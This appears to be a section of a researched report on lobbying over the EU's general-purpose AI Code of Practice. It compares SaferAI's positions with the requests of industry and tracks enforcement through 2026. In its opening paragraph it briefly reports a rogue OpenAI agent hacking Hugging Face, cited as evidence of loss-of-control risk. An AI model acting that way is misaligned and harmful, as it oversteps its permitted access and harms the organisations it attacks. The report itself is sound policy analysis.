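No reply from SaferAI to CDT, BEUC or Hugging Face has been found. SaferAI's framework partly supports CDT, because a company following it could drop a known risk such as discrimination only if scientists agreed that the risk was negligible. On loss of control, events have since supported SaferAI's position. Hugging Face had called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, but in July 2026 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face. The incident does not settle how a small developer should estimate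 such a risk, which was the more practical part of Hugging Face's objection.

### Compliance and enforcement since August 2025

In August 2025, Campos made a "rough guess" that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments, or seven or eight of the ten, by mid-2026. He said the AI Office would have to decide.

The legal timetable doesn't fit this very well. At the date Campos chose, companies already had to comply in full for new models, but the Commission could not yet penalise them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce anything until 2 August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

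He may have meant the share of commitments that companies would be meeting. That is more interesting but hard to check, because no public assessment of companies' current frameworks against all ten commitments has been found, and the most detailed documents go only to the AI Office. There are reasons to doubt the figure. Campos himself was not sure companies would meet the security goal in time. He also thought Commitment 8 required the biggest change in practice, and the Commission was still publishing advice on how to interpret it in October 2026.

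Enforcement so far has consisted mainly of requests for information. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a minor news site, reports that the Commission sent such requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The requests do not show that companies comply, though the Commission may get good answers.

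Papadatos warned in 2025 that the Code's success would depend on the Commission's political will and resources. By Stan's count, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. The chairs had wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, which appears to be the same unit.

No SaferAI position on enforcement from 2026 has been found, though it may have taken one. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties and to check companies' claims independently, but does not name SaferAI as a signatory.

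No SaferAI position has been found on the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July and expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). They postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not change the August start of enforcement for general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

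## How SaferAI's lobbying compared with industry's

The companies that would have to follow the Code had more money than SaferAI and more time with the Code's drafters. They still lost some of the arguments that mattered most to SaferAI. Their clearest gains were on discrimination and copyright, which were not the focus of SaferAI's work.

### Money

The digital industry declared spending 151 million euros a year on EU lobbying in 2025, up from 113 million in 2023. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) takes these Transparency Register figures from a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. In 2026 the two groups published a much lower figure, 73 million euros, in LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League*.

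The 2026 figure is lower because it counts only the 23 tech companies and associations that declare at least 1 million euros each, not because spending halved. It leaves out smaller spenders, which a total for the whole industry would include. The 23 declared almost 58% more than in 2020.

Both totals are based on the companies' own estimates. LobbyControl suspects that some large lobby groups declare too little, and across all industries it found at least 16 declarations of a million euros or more that looked implausibly high. The totals also cover the industry's lobbying on all EU laws, from consumer protection to telecoms. No figure for lobbying on the Code alone has been found.

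Dividing one of these totals by a nonprofit's budget means very little, since it compares a whole industry with one organisation. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, had a total budget of 1.99 million euros in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). The industry's 151 million euros is about 76 times that. But the budget also paid for work unrelated to EU lobbying, including an annual conference. If a quarter of it went on EU lobbying, the ratio would be about 300.

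A nonprofit's total budget is more useful as an upper limit on its lobbying spending than as an estimate of it. Meta alone declares spending at least 10 million euros a year on EU lobbying. Even if The Future Society had spent its entire budget on lobbying the EU, Meta would have spent five times as much. The same comparison can't be made for SaferAI until its declared budget is confirmed, though its known grants are small compared with Meta's spending.

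### Staff and meetings

Comparing staff numbers would be fairer, but of the organisations below, only The Future Society has confirmed figures for both staff and meetings. The other two nonprofits are the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

| Organisation | Date of register data | Money declared | Lobbying staff (FTE) | High-level Commission meetings |
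|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Meta | 11 May 2026 | At least €10 million, lobbying only | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Amazon | 11 May 2026 | €9 million, lobbying only | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Microsoft | 11 May 2026 | €7 million, lobbying only | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| The Future Society | 23 September 2024 | €1.99 million, whole budget | 2 | 7 |
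| Future of Life Institute | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| GovAI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Four part-time people fill The Future Society's two posts, one at 75% of full time, two at 50% and one at 25%. Their declared time includes research and interviews as well as advice to officials. The seven meetings may be six, since two entries have the same date, subject and official, and LobbyFacts warns of duplicates. Five were about the AI Act, and all took place before drafting of the Code began.

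The entry also shows that these nonprofits are not entirely independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute gave The Future Society 365,000 euros in 2023, or 18% of its budget. According to Campos, Markus Anderljung, one of the experts who led the Code's Working Group 4, works at GovAI. The chairs had to be independent, so this doesn't make GovAI a co-author of the Code, but it is a connection that a count of lobbyists would leave out.

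Across all subjects, business gets most of the high-level meetings. Companies had 40% of meetings with commissioners' personal staff, business associations 29% and NGOs 16%, according to an analysis that LobbyControl cites. The NGO share was 22% under the previous Commission.

The Parliament's records weakly support the same conclusion. Axel Voss, the German member who listed SaferAI among more than a hundred organisations at a copyright event, met OpenAI on 18 December 2024, the day before the second draft of the Code came out. He met the French model maker Mistral AI on 9 July 2025, the day before the final version came out. MP of the Week gives the subjects only as "AI" and "Artificial Intelligence", so neither meeting was necessarily about the Code.

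### Access to the drafters

The provider workshops gave companies a way to reach the chairs beyond the comments that every participant could send. The European AI Office planned these workshops for each round of drafting, on the grounds that the companies were the Code's "main addressees". Campos counts more than ten workshops, while those of late March 2025 are listed as the fourth in the official timetable, possibly because each round had several sessions.

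Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl, draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. It reports that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations as participants, but about 350 of them had no access to the provider workshops. US companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited.

In the working groups, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could respond with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, but sometimes had to do so before seeing the document under discussion.

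The difference matters because drafting is partly negotiation. In a small meeting, a company can explain why a measure won't work, hear the chairs' objection and offer other wording, while someone who sends a written comment gets one attempt per draft and may never learn why it failed. Insiders told the investigators that the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the workshops but hadn't, so a group like SaferAI could not easily respond to what companies had said there.

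Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own description of separate workshops for companies. The Commission's other argument, that the Code is mainly addressed to those companies, is much better, because the drafters needed to know what companies could do and the companies would decide whether to sign.

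Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. BEUC, the consumer organisation, criticised the third draft but welcomed the chairs' openness. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but companies had more contact with the people writing the text.

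Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, a delay that the need for technical advice does not explain. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

Access may have become more unequal after that. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June 2025 that leading US companies had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text, which would have kept other participants from responding to the changes. The article gives no details of the meetings, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, which had a stake in the outcome. But Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official and knew how the institution worked.

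The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS all had commercial ties to companies that make models. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, which could matter a good deal because hundreds of organisations sent them. In June 2025 the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, Euronews reported. Christoph Demmke, a professor who has studied conflicts of interest for the Parliament, thought the ties could be a problem but were not automatically a conflict.

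### What industry asked for

ACT, an association of app developers, responded to the European AI Office survey on the first draft by asking for several deletions. It wanted to remove the whole measure on deciding whether to develop or release a model. It argued that companies could not list their reasons for stopping "unless they can predict the future". It also opposed giving the AI Office the same information that a company used for its own decisions, and opposed describing tests in enough scientific detail for outsiders to check them.

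These were central to what SaferAI wanted. Its framework depends on a company deciding in advance how much risk would make it stop, and on outsiders being able to check the company's tests. A company can commit to stopping at a given test score without knowing which model will reach it, which weakens ACT's point about prediction.

Companies also lobbied national governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board, which would assess the finished Code. Google's German subsidiary filed six papers under its entry on the Code in the German parliament's lobby register. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that it sent them to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. It sent one of them, which was 102 pages long, to the economy ministry on 15 January, the day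 comments on the second draft were due. That paper may have been a copy of Google's survey response, but that is a guess.

Microsoft's requests are easier to study because its paper is public. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* among the submissions of Microsoft's German subsidiary, though the paper does not name its author on the first page. Microsoft sent the paper to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, nine days after the last round of written comments closed.

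Microsoft wanted testing by outsiders to be optional. The AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, it argued, and there were few qualified outsiders and no agreed standards for judging them. It also asked the drafters to:

- take harmful manipulation off the list of compulsory risks, because it depends on how a product uses the model
- drop the duty to record and report near misses
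- drop an early assessment due four weeks after a company notifies the Commission of a model, when training might not be finished
- require tests only in the languages a company says its model supports

Some of these requests are reasonable, since an assessment of an unfinished model can mislead, and SaferAI itself admitted that methods for linking test scores to real risks were immature. The request on near misses is harder to defend. Campos points out that aviation became safer partly by studying near misses, and an industry with few serious accidents to learn from needs that information more.

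Other nonprofits agreed with SaferAI on outside testing. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties, according to its entry in Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025).

Twelve European digital associations were milder in public, calling the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step in an open letter reported in Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The heads of 46 European companies, including Mistral AI and ASML, went furthest. In early July 2025 they asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties, which would have made the wording of the Code much less urgent. The Commission refused to delay enforcement, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported.

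### What changed between the drafts

Companies got some of what they asked for in the final Code, but on the safety measures they mostly did not.

| Subject | What industry wanted | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to proceed with a model | Delete the measure (ACT) | Still compulsory |
| Outside testing | Make it optional (Microsoft) | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Harmful manipulation | Take it off the compulsory list (Microsoft) | Still on the list |
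| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Take it off the compulsory list (Google, Microsoft) | Off the list since the third draft |
| Copyright checks on other firms' datasets | Weaken the duty (Google, Microsoft) | No separate measure |
| Whistleblower protection | No public request found | No separate commitment |

The clearest match between an industry request and a change to the Code concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that companies had to assess. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for this assessment to be optional. The third draft made it optional. The shared wording shows that the two competitors had coordinated their lobbying, though the timing doesn't prove that the drafters acted because of the request. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI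 Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested. The drafters did not reverse the change.

On copyright, early drafts told companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft required only that companies make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, and the final copyright chapter has no measure on the subject.

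An unnamed nonprofit representative told the investigators that industry had also resisted outside evaluation and measures to reduce risk, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The companies may have cared more about their training data, which would help explain why the subjects SaferAI worked on fared better than copyright.

The exceptions to outside testing look like a partial success for Microsoft. It had suggested encouraging such tests only when a model posed new risks, the company lacked its own experts, and it could find qualified outsiders. The final exceptions, for models similar to a safe earlier one and for companies that search for qualified testers and find none, resemble two of those conditions. But Microsoft wanted tests to be merely encouraged even when all three conditions were met, while the Code requires them unless an exception applies, even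 if a company has excellent experts of its own.

Campos said in August 2025 that whistleblower protection had been in three drafts and "died in the last draft", and he called this one of the Code's biggest failures. Under the third draft, companies would have committed not to retaliate against workers who told the AI Office or national authorities about systemic risks, and to tell workers every year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

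The final Safety and Security chapter still mentions retaliation, but it no longer makes every signatory promise not to retaliate. Commitment 8 instead requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter's examples of this include informing workers each year of the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. A company can point to other examples instead, such as a staff survey.

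Campos guessed, without being sure, that one of the biggest companies had pushed to remove the commitment on whistleblowers. Little public evidence supports this. Microsoft published its paper while the commitment was still in the draft, and the paper lists many things to remove without mentioning whistleblowers. Another company might have asked for the cut, or Microsoft might have done so elsewhere. Campos also suggested that the commitment might have been cut because the EU already has a separate law on whistleblowers. But that law protects people who report breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a worker who reports a serious risk that breaks no rule.

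Trade associations thought the final text had changed in their favor. Bitkom (2025), which represents Germany's digital industry, found it simpler and closer to the AI Act than the first drafts, though still too bureaucratic. BSA (2025), whose members include Microsoft, welcomed its protection of trade secrets.

### Who signed

Companies could refuse to sign the Code, a form of pressure that SaferAI could not match. The Code was voluntary, and it would have embarrassed the Commission if the largest companies had ignored it. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Nonprofits could only leave the drafting process, as Reporters Without Borders did, and some stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them. The companies also had help from the US government, which sent the Commission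 a letter objecting to the Code in April 2025.

Most of the large Western model makers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral signed within weeks of asking for the two-year pause. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which SaferAI had worked on, so it has to show in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its signature is little evidence of how it handles safety in practice. Campos described xAI as so focused on building more capable models that safety work happened at the last minute or not at all.

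Meta refused to sign the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati write that it announced this in February 2025, months before the text was final, while Corporate Europe Observatory describes its early position as a refusal unless the Code changed significantly. In July, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, confirmed that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act. Campos expected Meta to look for lenient interpretations of the law and the AI Office to respond gradually, possibly fining it after a year to eighteen months, between August 2026 and February 2027.
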